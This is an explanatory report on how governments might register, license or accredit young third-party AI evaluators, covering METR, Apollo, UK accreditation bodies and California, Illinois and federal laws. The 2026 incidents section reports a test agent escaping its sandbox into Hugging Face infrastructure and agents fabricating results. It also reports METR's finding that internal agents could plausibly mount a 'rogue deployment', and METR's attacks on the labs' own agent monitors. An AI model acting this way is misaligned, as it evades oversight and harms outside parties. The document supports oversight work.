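# Accrediting Third-Party AI Evaluators That Have No Track Record

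## Who evaluates AI systems from outside, and why governments want to recognise them

Third-party AI evaluators are organisations that test AI systems, or check how the companies behind them manage risk, and that are not part of those companies or of the customers and governments relying on the results. Until 2026 they worked mostly by private arrangement with a handful of AI developers. Governments have now begun to recognise them, in ways that range from listing them publicly to licensing them, and some laws will soon require large developers to hire one. But nearly all the specialist evaluators are less than five years old, so a regulator may have only a few published reports to judge them by, or none, whereas it could examine decades of work when choosing an accountancy firm.

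### Evaluations, audits and third parties

An evaluation usually means a test of an AI system. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published in 2024 by the British government's own testing team, the AI Security Institute, is still a good guide to the methods. The simplest is a long set of questions with a marking scheme written by specialists, and a second AI model often does the marking. In other tests, testers give the model software tools and a goal, such as finding a piece of text hidden on a target computer, and see whether it succeeds. In red teaming, specialists spend time trying to get dangerous help from the model. Slower still is an uplift study, which compares how well people do a task with the model's help and with existing tools such as internet search.

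In 2024 the institute thought this science "too nascent" for an evaluation to certify safety. Testers were not much more confident two years later. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Anka Reuel, who studies evaluations at Stanford, said "It's a mess" and that each step from testing a model to testing a whole system, or several systems acting together, adds new sources of variation to the result.

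*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit as a systematic, evidence-based process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to give assurance that its information is accurate or that it meets the relevant standards. If a developer claims that it tested a model for knowledge of biological weapons before its staff began using it, an evaluator might run a similar test again. An auditor would ask for the logs and the sign-off, check the dates, and interview the people who did the work. The two jobs overlap, since an auditor may want fresh tests, but they require different skills, and being good at one is weak evidence of being good at the other.

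Audits also differ in how much the auditor has to trust the company. Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels". At the lowest, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about one system's properties. At the highest, the auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. They place the best current practice at level one, recommend level two as a near-term goal for the leading developers, and consider levels three and four not yet feasible.

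In a first-party check, a supplier tests its own product. In a second-party check, the customer tests it, and in a third-party check, an organisation with no stake in either business does. In AI, the developer's safety team is the first party, a bank trying out a model before buying it is the second, and an outside testing organisation is the third. The AI industry has not settled who should pay the third party.

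The case for third-party evaluation rests partly on incentives. A company racing to release a product also decides whether that product is too risky to release, and Brundage and colleagues point to internal pressure on safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early. They argue that publishing everything would not solve this, because many of the details that matter are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret. Someone outside the company therefore needs access to them.

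### The field in late 2026

The best-known evaluator, METR, was founded by Beth Barnes, who left OpenAI in the summer of 2022 partly because she felt that a neutral outside body should be developing AI evaluations. It began as ARC Evals, part of a safety nonprofit called the Alignment Research Center. It became independent in December 2023 as METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) and had 20 employees early in 2024, according to TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*. CNBC (2026) reported that it still had fewer than 50 full-time staff in October 2026. Its funding has grown faster than its staff. METR received $13.6 million in contributions in 2024, and in August 2026 it announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. Commitments are promises that may be spread over years, so the two figures are not strictly comparable. Nearly all of this money comes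 from donors. METR takes no funding from AI companies, though it does accept "significant free tokens", meaning free use of their models.

METR's work shows some of what a leading evaluator does. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes the group's first Frontier Risk Report, for which it got access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with non-public information about how the companies used them. It concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge. METR staff have also spent three weeks at a time attacking the systems Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own agents, and found new weaknesses in both. METR has had lapses of its own, and disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public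 models and later probed its infrastructure, though it believed they had reached nothing sensitive.

Apollo Research, which launched publicly in May 2023, specialises in scheming, the covert pursuit by an AI system of goals its developers did not intend. It tested OpenAI's o1 model before release (*Apollo 18-Month Update*, 2024). It is often grouped with the nonprofits, but in January 2026 it became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. Apollo Research (2026) explained that it expected demand for its work to outgrow what a nonprofit could serve. It raised a first round of venture capital and reserved a board seat for a director independent of both the company and its funders. It also set up a product arm to sell monitoring tools for AI agents, first to companies at the frontier of building or using them, some of which it may also be evaluating. Its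 team page lists about three dozen staff.

Transluce is younger, having launched in October 2024. It is a nonprofit that builds tools for examining AI systems. One of them, Docent, helps people analyse long records of what an AI agent did, and other evaluators, including METR and Apollo, have used it. Built In's company listing, *Transluce*, gives it 20 employees, and Transluce promised in a job advertisement, *People Operations Manager*, to grow to more than 40 within a year. In an appeal for an $11 million annual budget, it said that earned revenue made up about a fifth of its funding. Transluce also set up the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group whose standard, AEF-1, sets minimum conditions of access, transparency and independence for outside evaluations.

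Vals AI is a start-up that sells measurements of how well AI models do the work of lawyers, bankers, engineers and doctors. It builds its own benchmarks and keeps the test questions private so that developers cannot train on them. Sacra's *Vals AI* gives the company's founding year as 2024. On 13 August 2026 its chief executive, Krishnan (2026), announced a $40 million investment at a valuation of $400 million in *Series A*. CNBC reported that the company had grown from eight employees to roughly 30 during the year, so most of its staff have been there for less than a year.

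Large professional firms are far bigger than evaluators such as METR. The prominent example is the consulting company Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, is placing evaluators inside Anthropic. When Accenture and Anthropic expanded their commercial partnership, Anthropic said that about 30,000 Accenture professionals would be trained on its Claude models, roughly 600 times METR's staff. Firms like Accenture are well established and have many clients, but this kind of work on frontier models is new to everyone. NPR described Faculty's September 2026 arrangement with Anthropic as the first embedded third-party evaluation partnership in the field.

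An evaluator's work depends a good deal on what the developer allows. Brundage and colleagues found that access to non-public material usually comes through one-off contracts whose terms outsiders rarely see, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological capabilities, agreed to five business days with OpenAI's Astra model before release and, as NPR reported from its disclosure, got four. AEF-1 notes that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Even the lightest tier of testing that the AI Security Institute described in 2024, an automated screen for possible concerns, took one to two weeks including quality checks and reporting. A report based on four days of access is therefore weak evidence about the model, and probably about the evaluator too.

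### What changed in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal prototype, inside a sandbox, an environment meant to be isolated from outside systems. An agent escaped and, according to Tech Policy Press, which drew on OpenAI's account, chained together several exploits to break into infrastructure belonging to Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Nobody noticed for days. Anthropic also published a postmortem on three real-world incidents in its own cybersecurity evaluations, which MINT Research's *AI Security and Frontier Hazards* (2026) linked to a further incident at Meta. By then METR had recorded 44 cases of agents built by leading companies doing things their users had not wanted, escaping from tests or fabricating results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges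 independent root-cause investigations*.

The OpenAI and Anthropic incidents happened during safety testing. This matters for recognition because dangerous-capability tests are themselves hazardous, and a careless evaluator could cause the kind of harm it is meant to warn about. Anthropic's recommended fixes included tighter control of internet connections, closer monitoring and better assurance about vendors.

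After the incident, OpenAI invited METR to investigate, and two METR employees and a contractor wrote a postmortem, for which METR took no payment. But two experts quoted by Common Dreams said that, as far as they knew, everyone who had examined the incident had done so with OpenAI's consent, and that no government agency had both the mandate and the expertise to investigate without it. Senator Maria Cantwell used a Senate Commerce Committee hearing that month to press for federal testing.

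In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development of advanced models and pledged to embed independent evaluators in his company; OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly endorsed the idea. Embedded evaluators get something like an employee's access over a long period, instead of a few days with a finished model. One reason for this is that dangerous systems can do damage inside a company before any customer sees them. "External deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm," Marius Hobbhahn, chief executive of Apollo Research, said in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). In November Apollo published details of a pilot with OpenAI in which six evaluators worked for four months, covering training, testing and internal use.

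In September, more than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter asking companies for firmer terms, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. They wanted companies to give several evaluation groups the same access as their own safety staff and to leave editorial control with the evaluators. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had mishandled sensitive company information. Two of them believed they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with third-party evaluators, which OpenAI disputed.

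On 29 September, at the White House, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI signed a one-page accord with President Trump. They committed to monitor their systems' capabilities and whether those systems follow human intentions, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices. The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding". CNBC noted that it left much open, including how the evaluators would be funded, what access they would get and to whom they would report. Anthropic had made a similar point in mid-September when it announced its arrangement with Accenture, saying that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should be allowed to see or how they should report their findings.

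### Why recognition, and why it is hard

California enacted two laws on verification bodies and auditors in September. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that Illinois will require independent audits of the largest developers from 2028. A bipartisan House bill would have the Commerce Department accredit auditors, according to Rep. Ted Lieu's office. Nearly 30 countries have backed a joint statement calling for independent evaluation.

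When a law requires a company to hire an independent evaluator, the company will decide who qualifies unless someone else does, and it has an incentive to choose a lenient or cheap one. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, a policy nonprofit that has promoted government licensing of evaluators, told CNBC that without government oversight they could come to depend on the big labs for revenue and "start rubber-stamping stuff". Most governments also lack the staff to do all the testing themselves. Recognising private evaluators lets them use outside expertise while keeping some control over its quality.

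In older professions, much of that judgement rests on a track record of past work that others can check. The record is evidence of the assessor's competence, and it gives the assessor something to lose by doing bad work. Laws are naming AI evaluators as a profession before most of them have had time to show publicly whether they are competent. METR has been independent for three years, Transluce has existed for two, and the first embedded evaluations are only months old. Much of the evaluators' work is covered by confidentiality agreements, so a regulator cannot easily check it. That work also consists largely of testing models, whereas Illinois will ask for compliance audits.

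## Registration, designation, licensing and accreditation

A government that wants to mark an evaluator as fit to work can register, designate or license it, or rely on an accreditation body to assess it. These options require very different amounts of evidence, which matters most for an evaluator with little past work to show.

| Form | Who decides | What they check | What the body may then do | How it loses the status |
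|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | The keeper of an official list | Usually only what the body discloses about its owners, staff and activities | Appear on the list, and sometimes use a protected title | It stops filing, or the keeper finds a false disclosure |
| Designation | A public authority | Published criteria for a stated role | Fill that role, often with legal effect for its findings | The authority withdraws the status when the body no longer meets the criteria |
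| Licence | A government regulator | Whether the body can do the work to a required standard, before and after it starts | Do work that is illegal without a licence | The regulator suspends or revokes the licence, or attaches conditions |
| Accreditation | An accreditation body | Competence and impartiality for a defined scope, against a technical standard | Issue reports or certificates as an accredited body within that scope | The accreditation body suspends or withdraws the status, or narrows its scope |

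An evaluator can often register on the day it opens, so registration is evidence of who runs it and little else. Some registers are stricter. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) uses "professional registration" to mean that an authority has assessed a person's skills, knowledge and experience against professional standards, as with teachers and dentists.

Designation mainly changes the legal effect of an evaluator's findings, and presumably not its staff's expertise. The EU's AI Act, for example, relies on "notified bodies", assessors that member states designate to check certain high-risk systems before they go on sale. BSI, the British standards and certification company, began offering assessments of biometric AI in October 2026 while it was still seeking that status. Until it is designated, according to Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes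 spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*, BSI can help clients prepare for the formal assessment but cannot provide the certification itself.

A licence is required to do the work it covers, while accreditation is usually optional, so a firm without it may still sell audits and customers decide whether it matters to them. Governments can combine the forms, for example by accepting accreditation as evidence in an application for designation. They also do not always use the words in these senses. The House bill on AI auditors would have the Commerce Department accredit them, but deciding who may fill a legal role is designation, or licensing if nobody else may do the work.

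### The accreditation chain

Suppose a company selling software to hospitals wants to show customers that it manages its AI responsibly. It hires a certification body such as BSI, whose auditors compare the company's policies, risk assessments and records with ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems. If they are satisfied, BSI issues a certificate. An accreditation body assesses BSI itself. In Britain this is the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS), whose assessors examine a certifier's procedures and people and watch its auditors at work. According to UKAS, accreditation confirms that a certifier is competent, impartial and consistent.

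UKAS has to meet a standard, ISO/IEC 17011, and accreditation bodies from other countries review whether it does. Bodies that pass sign an arrangement to accept one another's accreditations, so a certificate from a UKAS-accredited firm is recognised abroad. Two international associations used to run these arrangements, ILAC mainly for laboratories and IAF for certifiers. The AIQI Consortium, which works on quality standards for AI, reported that they would merge to form the Global Accreditation Cooperation in January 2026. By August, the certification company PECB (2026) was describing UKAS as a participant in the new organisation's arrangement.

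The standard that an accreditation body applies depends on the work:

- ISO/IEC 17025 covers laboratories that test or calibrate things. An evaluator that runs tests on an AI model would belong here.
- ISO/IEC 17020 covers inspection, in which an expert examines a product, process or installation and judges whether it meets requirements. A check of the security controls around a model might fit.
- ISO/IEC 17021-1 covers bodies that certify management systems. ISO (2025) supplements it with ISO/IEC 42006, for bodies that certify AI management systems.
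- ISO/IEC 17024 covers bodies that certify people.

NABCB, India's accreditation board for certifiers, sets out the requirements of 17021-1 and 42006 side by side in its *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist for applicants. A certifier may not advise its certification clients on AI management, information security, data protection or risk management, and may not carry out their internal audits. People who have advised a client normally stay off its audits for two years. The certifier also needs insurance, or something equivalent, in proportion to its clients' revenue. This could be a heavy burden for a newcomer, since a 30-person firm that certified a leading AI developer would need cover scaled to the developer's revenue.

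Every auditor must be able to apply knowledge of AI, management systems and auditing, but expertise in the client's technology can be spread across the team. The team must be able to trace signs of a serious incident back to the part of the client's management system that failed. These requirements concern people, procedures and money, so a new firm with experienced staff could meet many of them before issuing any certificates. It would still need a client willing to let the accreditation body watch an audit.

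### What accreditation for ISO/IEC 42006 leaves open

None of this shows that a certifier can test a model for dangerous abilities. An auditor working to ISO/IEC 42001 asks whether the company has a process for finding risks, whether somebody is responsible for it, and whether the records show that people followed it. Testing a model for biological misuse takes biologists who can tell a useful answer from a merely plausible one, engineers who can get the model to perform at its best, and an environment that an AI agent cannot break out of. The clause headings that ISO lists for 42006 all concern the auditing of a management system, including audit time, sampling across sites, certification documents and recertification.

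Anthropic is an example of this gap. OneAdvanced, a British software company, named Anthropic among the organisations certified to ISO/IEC 42001 in a February 2026 press release about its own certificate. Later that year Anthropic disclosed the three incidents in its cybersecurity evaluations. The certifier did not necessarily make a mistake, because the certificate covers only a company's process for managing risk, and a company with a sound process can still run a test that goes wrong.

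ISO/IEC 17025 would be a better fit, but it is hard to apply to frontier AI. A laboratory is accredited for particular kinds of test, and it has to show that its methods are valid and that it understands the uncertainty in its results. This works well for the strength of concrete, because laboratories agree on how to crush a sample. Testers of frontier AI have no such agreement, and they revise their methods as the models change. An accreditation body could probably accredit an evaluator to run one fixed benchmark correctly, but that would leave open the harder question of whether the benchmark would reveal the danger. BSI's new testing service for applications built on language models measures such things as factual consistency, toxicity and the quality of summaries. The results are useful to chatbot buyers, but a regulator would learn little from them about bioweapons.

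### Why Britain started with individuals

By the British government's count, more than 524 companies were selling AI assurance in the UK, and it thought the quality of their services was unclear. AI assurance is the government's term for measuring and communicating whether AI systems are trustworthy. The government's September 2025 roadmap compared three remedies: certifying or registering individual professionals, certifying the processes that firms use, and accrediting the firms.

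Certifying a process means giving a quality mark to a method, such as one for auditing for bias. The government thought this premature because the relevant standards were new and few firms had adopted them. A certificate would also make it harder to change a method as practice improved, and might imply a consensus that did not exist. Certification could be slow and expensive too. Products going through the Common Criteria, an established cybersecurity scheme, took six months to a year on average, and many firms opted out because of the cost.

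The government doubted that anyone could write general requirements for accrediting assurance firms, because the firms offer so many kinds of service. The standards that accredited bodies might certify against were also few and narrow. The government saw accredited certification of management systems as the most feasible form of accreditation for the time being.

The government gave priority to certifying individuals. This would let firms show that they employed skilled people, and there was already some demand for it from professional bodies. But the government thought it too early to set up a regulator for the profession, since nobody had settled which skills an AI assurer needs. It therefore planned a consortium to write a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework, and to map the information that assurers need from their clients.

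Certifying individuals first would help new evaluators. A firm founded last month can employ people with ten years of relevant experience, and personal certificates would make that visible. But many of the worst problems lie with firms. A certified auditor may work for a company that gets most of its income from one client, or have four days with a model when the job needs twenty. Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025), in *Going pro?*, interviewed 15 professionals and experts who echoed calls for accreditation and certification but disagreed about who should provide them. Some also doubted that certification would make practice consistent enough to improve results.

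The consortium started in June 2026, nine months after the roadmap, under BCS, the professional body for IT. Its members include UKAS, BSI, the National Physical Laboratory and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body. Its first-year tasks include the code, the skills framework and a process for registering practitioners. techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) named auditing as the likely starting point for professional certification. In September, techUK's *One year on* (2026) described the main pieces as still under way. The trade association was also still asking what the government's £11 million innovation fund should prioritise "as it opens for applications", although the roadmap had promised a first round in the spring. The National Physical Laboratory has meanwhile launched a Centre for AI Measurement, which may matter more for evaluators in the long run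 because accredited testing depends on agreed ways to measure.

UKAS moved faster, but on the narrower task of accrediting bodies that certify AI management systems. In September 2025 it had seven certification bodies close to accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 and twelve more applying, and its assessors were observing audits in Britain, the United States, China and India. BSI (2025) announced in November that it was the first to be accredited. ISOQAR, another British certifier, had also been accredited by March 2026, according to Manufacturing Chemist's *ISOQAR among first UK bodies to gain UKAS accreditation* (2026). In August UKAS accredited PECB to certify people who implement or audit AI management systems. This partly fills a gap criticised in the roadmap, which was that no UKAS-accredited organisation issued certificates of competence in AI assurance, but it also covers only management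 systems and not model testing.

### The argument for licensing

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark of Anthropic make the fullest case for licensing in *Regulatory Markets* (2026). Anthropic would presumably be among the companies required to hire the licensed bodies. Hadfield and Clark argue that governments write technical rules too slowly, and that industry standards bodies work faster but end up making choices about fairness and acceptable risk for which voters cannot hold them to account.

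In the proposed regulatory market, the government sets an outcome, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and licenses several private regulators, each with its own way of achieving it. AI companies must buy the services of one of these regulators and may switch between them. Besides evaluating companies, the regulators can set requirements and collect fines. They compete on cost and efficiency but in theory not on leniency, because a regulator that misses the government's outcome risks losing its licence. Officials oversee perhaps five or ten regulators instead of a thousand companies, and the guaranteed demand attracts investment in better regulatory methods.

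Hadfield and Clark work through an example that is close to what METR or Apollo does. The government sets a date by which developers of frontier models must have a contract with a licensed red-teaming company. A panel of experts judges applicants against the general principle that their work should warrant high confidence that skilled attackers could not use a model to improve non-state groups' ability to produce biological toxins. The panel decides the first cases on the applicants' submissions, reviews licence holders frequently at the start, and adds more specific measures as it learns. Applicants do not need a long history, which makes the scheme attractive for a new field.

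The weak point is measuring outcomes. Officials can count car crashes and compare one private regulator's clients with another's. Biological attacks are so rare that ten years without one would be almost no evidence of the quality of anyone's red teaming. The panel would have to judge the methods instead, much as an accreditation body does, and would face the same shortage of agreed methods. If it could not tell careful work from careless work, private regulators would end up competing on leniency instead of cost. To avoid this, officials could test the private regulators directly. Hadfield and Clark suggest something similar for drones, where the government would try to break into systems that a licensed regulator oversees.

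They acknowledge other risks. A market with two or three AI companies may be too small to support competing regulators, and frontier AI is close to that. Licensing changes whom a government has to oversee, but the government would still need its own technical experts who can recognise bad work, and enough money to use them. They cite the American aviation regulator's underfunded oversight of Boeing before the 737 MAX crashes as a warning.

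### Scale AI and other hard cases

In February 2025 the US AI Safety Institute, a government testing body, chose Scale AI, a company that mainly supplies training data to AI developers. FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation* called it the first outside evaluator authorised to assess models on the institute's behalf. This authorisation was neither a licence nor an accreditation. Other firms could still test models without permission, and neither FedScoop nor Scale AI described any finding of competence against a standard. The two organisations agreed to develop tests together, which developers could take voluntarily, and each developer could choose whether to share the results with the institute.

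Designation comes closest, since a public body picked a company for a role. But the announcement set out no criteria for rivals to meet and no procedure for removing Scale if its circumstances changed. Within four months, in June 2025, Meta, which develops its own frontier models, paid more than $14 billion for 49% of Scale, and Scale's chief executive left to join Meta, according to the Wikipedia article *Scale AI*. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, a certifier has to treat ownership as a possible threat to its impartiality, document how it deals with the threat, and refuse the work if the threat is too great. The agreement as announced contained no comparable requirement.

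The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with developers under which the government itself would evaluate models before release, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Later that month Scale AI's *AI Is Moving at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) presented the partnership as a model for national policy, with outside evaluators doing the technical testing and the government interpreting the results. Scale has a commercial interest in that division of labour. The government does not seem to have said publicly what the agreement produced, so it is hard to count the agreement as evidence for or against Scale's competence.

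A developer's own choice of evaluator is even further from recognition. When Anthropic brings in Faculty, no official has judged Faculty fit for the work, and Anthropic decides what its evaluators may see and whether to keep them. Groves and colleagues would call this second-party assessment, because they reserve "third-party" for reviewers who have no contract with the company under review, although they admit that the line is often blurred.

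A developer's choice of evaluator is some evidence that the evaluator is competent, because developers understand the technical work better than most regulators and don't want to waste their engineers' time on an incompetent tester. But developers also have an incentive to choose a lenient evaluator, and an outsider can't tell from the contract which motive led to the choice. A regulator could limit the problem with fairly little effort by keeping the right to reject the developer's candidate.

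### Who vouches for the accreditor

Someone has to vouch for the accreditor too. In Britain, the government does this partly by appointing UKAS under a memorandum of understanding, though UKAS operates independently. Accreditation bodies abroad also review its work, and such reviews can catch an accreditor that cuts corners, for instance by approving certifiers without watching them work.

Peer review is much weaker against a mistake that all the peers share. If ISO/IEC 42001 certificates turned out to be useless for predicting which companies have serious AI incidents, accreditors in Britain, the Netherlands and India could all have followed the standards faithfully and still been wrong. To discover this, someone outside the accreditation chain would have to compare certificates with later incidents. That work falls outside the role of UKAS, which does not police or monitor markets.

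The accreditors are also new to AI. UKAS had to set up a technical advisory committee to define good AI certification, and hired outside specialists to help. That was a sensible way to start, but it means that a UKAS accreditation for AI rests on about a year of experience. UKAS also sits on the consortium that is defining the profession's skills, alongside BSI, which it accredits. Both have expertise the consortium needs, but their joint membership makes it more important to include members with nothing to sell, such as the Ada Lovelace Institute.

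There is still no body to accredit evaluators that test AI models for dangerous abilities. A general accreditation body could check an evaluator's record-keeping and independence, but would struggle to judge whether the evaluator's biologists had asked a model the right questions. Government testing teams such as the AI Security Institute and CAISI are more likely candidates, since they work on the same problems and could compare an evaluator's findings with their own.

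## What current laws ask an evaluator to prove

No accreditor can yet judge tests for dangerous AI abilities, but lawmakers have acted anyway. In 2026, California, Connecticut and Illinois enacted laws on outside AI evaluators, and members of Congress proposed several more. Two European texts already applied. A new evaluator would want to know who decides whether it is fit to work, what evidence they accept, whether that evidence must include past work, and whether any company must hire it.

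Hardly any of these texts clearly require a firm to have evaluated anything before. Most ask for expert staff, a written method and independence from the company being assessed. The U.S. texts leave much of the detail to officials, who have not written it yet and could still require past work.

### California's SB 813

SB 813, which California's governor signed on 9 September 2026, creates an official designation, independent verification organisation (IVO), to be awarded by the state's Government Operations Agency. Evaluators do not have to apply, and auditors without the designation may go on working. The agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the application requirements, the criteria and the procedures for withdrawing the designation, according to the text of the law reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification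 Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) instead describes 2028 as the date by which would-be IVOs must hold the designation, but the law's deadline applies to the agency.

An applicant will have to submit its qualifications, information that addresses the agency's criteria, the benchmarks and methods it proposes to use, and whatever documents the agency needs to check all this. The agency can choose its own criteria, but it must at least consider whether the applicant meets four:

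- It can assess the risks of an AI system or model and identify the metrics and methods behind its assessment.
- It employs or "otherwise" engages people with enough technical expertise.
- It identifies and manages conflicts of interest.
- It does not depend on the assessed company for its operations or management, and is free from that company's control when it reaches conclusions.

A firm could meet all four requirements before its first job. Contractors' expertise counts, so a founder with a few biologists and security engineers on call might qualify.

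The law defines an IVO as an auditor that the agency has designated as having "demonstrated expertise" in assessing AI risks. "Demonstrated" could mean that an applicant must point to risk assessments it has already done, or only that it must have good staff and a sound method. The application rules favour the looser reading, because they emphasise qualifications and proposed methods and don't mention past reports. But the agency may add to the four criteria, must align them with existing audit and assurance standards as far as practicable, and may consult existing auditors. Established auditors would benefit from a rule that counts years of practice, and such a rule would look reasonable on paper.

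The law is also unclear about what kind of work counts. It defines an AI auditor as someone who audits the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law, and an IVO as a kind of AI auditor. This fits an accountancy firm better than METR, which mostly tests models. Yet a later clause lets an IVO register without auditing compliance with state law. The sensible interpretation is that a testing organisation can hold the title, but the agency will have to say so explicitly. It will also have to decide whether to limit each designation to a field, as accreditation bodies do, because otherwise specialists in hiring software and in biological weapons would hold the same title.

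An IVO may accept payment at reasonable market rates from the company it assesses, as long as neither the payment nor its amount depends on the result. This rules out a bonus for a clean report and probably an inflated fee. An evaluator with only one large client may still worry about losing next year's contract, and new evaluators are the most likely to be in that position. The agency can consider this when it assesses conflicts of interest.

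The grounds that the agency must consider for suspending or terminating a designation mostly concern honesty and proper procedure: failure to follow appropriate standards, material misrepresentation, conflicts of interest, inadequate documentation and lapses in cybersecurity. An IVO that is honest and well organized but bad at finding problems would have to fall under the remaining ground, conduct that reasonably calls its integrity, objectivity or competence into question. The cybersecurity ground needs careful drafting. METR itself disclosed the theft of its access key, and IVOs would have a reason to disclose less if the agency punished disclosed lapses as heavily as concealed ones.

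Each IVO must send the agency and the Legislature an annual report, starting no sooner than a year after designation. The report must summarise the IVO's standards and methods and describe relevant changes in its governance, its funding and the information in its application. The law does not require the IVO to list its assessments, report its findings or disclose whether a later incident proved it wrong. Unless the agency asks for more, it could learn little about an IVO's competence beyond what it knew from the application, even after years of reports.

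SB 813 does not require anyone to hire an IVO or undergo an audit in order to develop, deploy or operate AI in California. The main legal benefit of doing so is that, if someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit performed to a standard identified under the law is relevant to the case, though not conclusive.

An earlier version of the bill was more ambitious. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) analyses the bill as amended on 16 June, which Fathom sponsored and tech trade associations opposed. It would have created a state commission to write minimum standards for legal compliance and "advanced" standards for systems that went well beyond them. IVOs would have been "super-auditors", able to verify that a system had reached an appropriate level of risk and would stay there. The enacted law has no commission or advanced standards, and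 it doesn't require IVOs to be able to verify this. An IVO now has to be able to assess risks and explain its measurements, which is far easier for a newcomer to show. However, two IVOs could assess the same model against different standards, and buyers would have to work out which standard was better.

### California's register of auditors

AB 1405, a companion law also enacted in September 2026, creates a public register of AI auditors. Kalkar and colleagues report that auditors must register with the Government Operations Agency by 2029. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1405* (2025) describes the bill as introduced. The start date has since moved from 2027 to 2029, and other details may have changed too.

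In the 2025 version, an auditor would have to register before conducting any audit required by a state statute. To register, it would pay a fee and supply its contact details, a description of its services in up to 200 words, and the types of AI system it was qualified to audit. It would list only the qualifications and accreditations it "wishes to provide", so an auditor with none could leave that field blank and still register.

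The most useful item for a regulator was a standard operating procedure detailed enough for an outsider to judge whether the auditor followed generally accepted best practice. A firm with no clients yet could use it to show how it plans to work. But a regulator needs an accepted practice to compare it with, and the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, told the committee that AI auditing lacked comprehensive standards. The committee replied that many AI auditing firms already existed, largely because of a law New York City passed in 2021 that requires audits of automated hiring tools. Experience auditing hiring tools is weak evidence that a firm can audit a frontier developer.

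The 2025 bill also had a channel for reporting misconduct by registered auditors. The agency would have kept these reports for as long as the auditor stayed on the register and for ten years afterwards. If the enacted version is similar, the register will slowly accumulate evidence of misconduct, but much less evidence of which auditors are good.

Both California laws create ways to recognise auditors but little demand for them. In July 2026 the committee noted that California had not yet enacted any requirement for independent AI audits.

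### Connecticut, Ohio and Illinois

Connecticut's HB 5222, passed in May 2026, sets up a pilot in which the Department of Consumer Protection can approve up to five IVOs. In their paper comparing the American laws and bills, Kalkar and colleagues describe IVOs as expert-led bodies that will assess AI systems against state risk standards. Companies take part voluntarily, and a verified company can obtain "evidentiary support" in civil cases. The paper mentions no minimum amount of past work that an IVO must have done.

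Connecticut's cap of five may matter more to newcomers than the criteria. Without a cap, an unknown firm would only have to meet the criteria, but if ten qualified firms apply for five places, officials have to rank them, and comparing the length of their client lists is an easy way to do it. Connecticut could avoid this by reserving a place or two for firms without a client list. A pilot with state-set standards suits this approach because officials can compare how the five firms evaluate similar systems.

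Ohio's HB 628, introduced in December 2025, would have the state attorney general license IVOs. The scheme is voluntary, so "designation" would be a more accurate word than the bill's "licence". Applicants would have to be independent of the AI industry and have methods rigorous enough for the risks they choose to assess. The last condition helps small specialists, because a group that knows only about biological misuse would not have to cover cybersecurity. The attorney general could revoke the status if the IVO lost its independence or its methods became obsolete. Virginia has only commissioned a study of whether IVOs would be useful.

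Illinois does the opposite of California. Its SB 315, enacted in July 2026, requires large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028, but doesn't name anyone to decide who may carry it out. According to Kalkar and colleagues, auditors must be "competent" and "financially independent" of frontier companies. The developer hiring the auditor will therefore be the first to judge its competence. A court or a state official might disagree later, but probably only after something had gone wrong. Tam, a lawyer, describes the Illinois duty as a compliance audit in *United States*, a summary of the American requirements for frontier developers. A developer could reasonably conclude that a firm experienced in auditing companies is competent for this, even if it has never tested a model.

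Illinois developers cannot rely on other states' lists either. California's agency may publish its criteria as late as the day the Illinois requirement starts, and will then need time to process applications.

### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed licensing scheme is in a federal bill, H.R. 9925, which has not become law. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) announced it on 23 July 2026. Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it with Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and two more members of each party. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that it went to committee the same day.

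The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, and it would require two kinds of outside review. A large developer (over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years) would need an annual outside audit of whether it follows its own published safety framework. A very large developer (over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending) would also have to hire a licensed independent verification organization (IVO) to judge whether the framework and safeguards are good enough.

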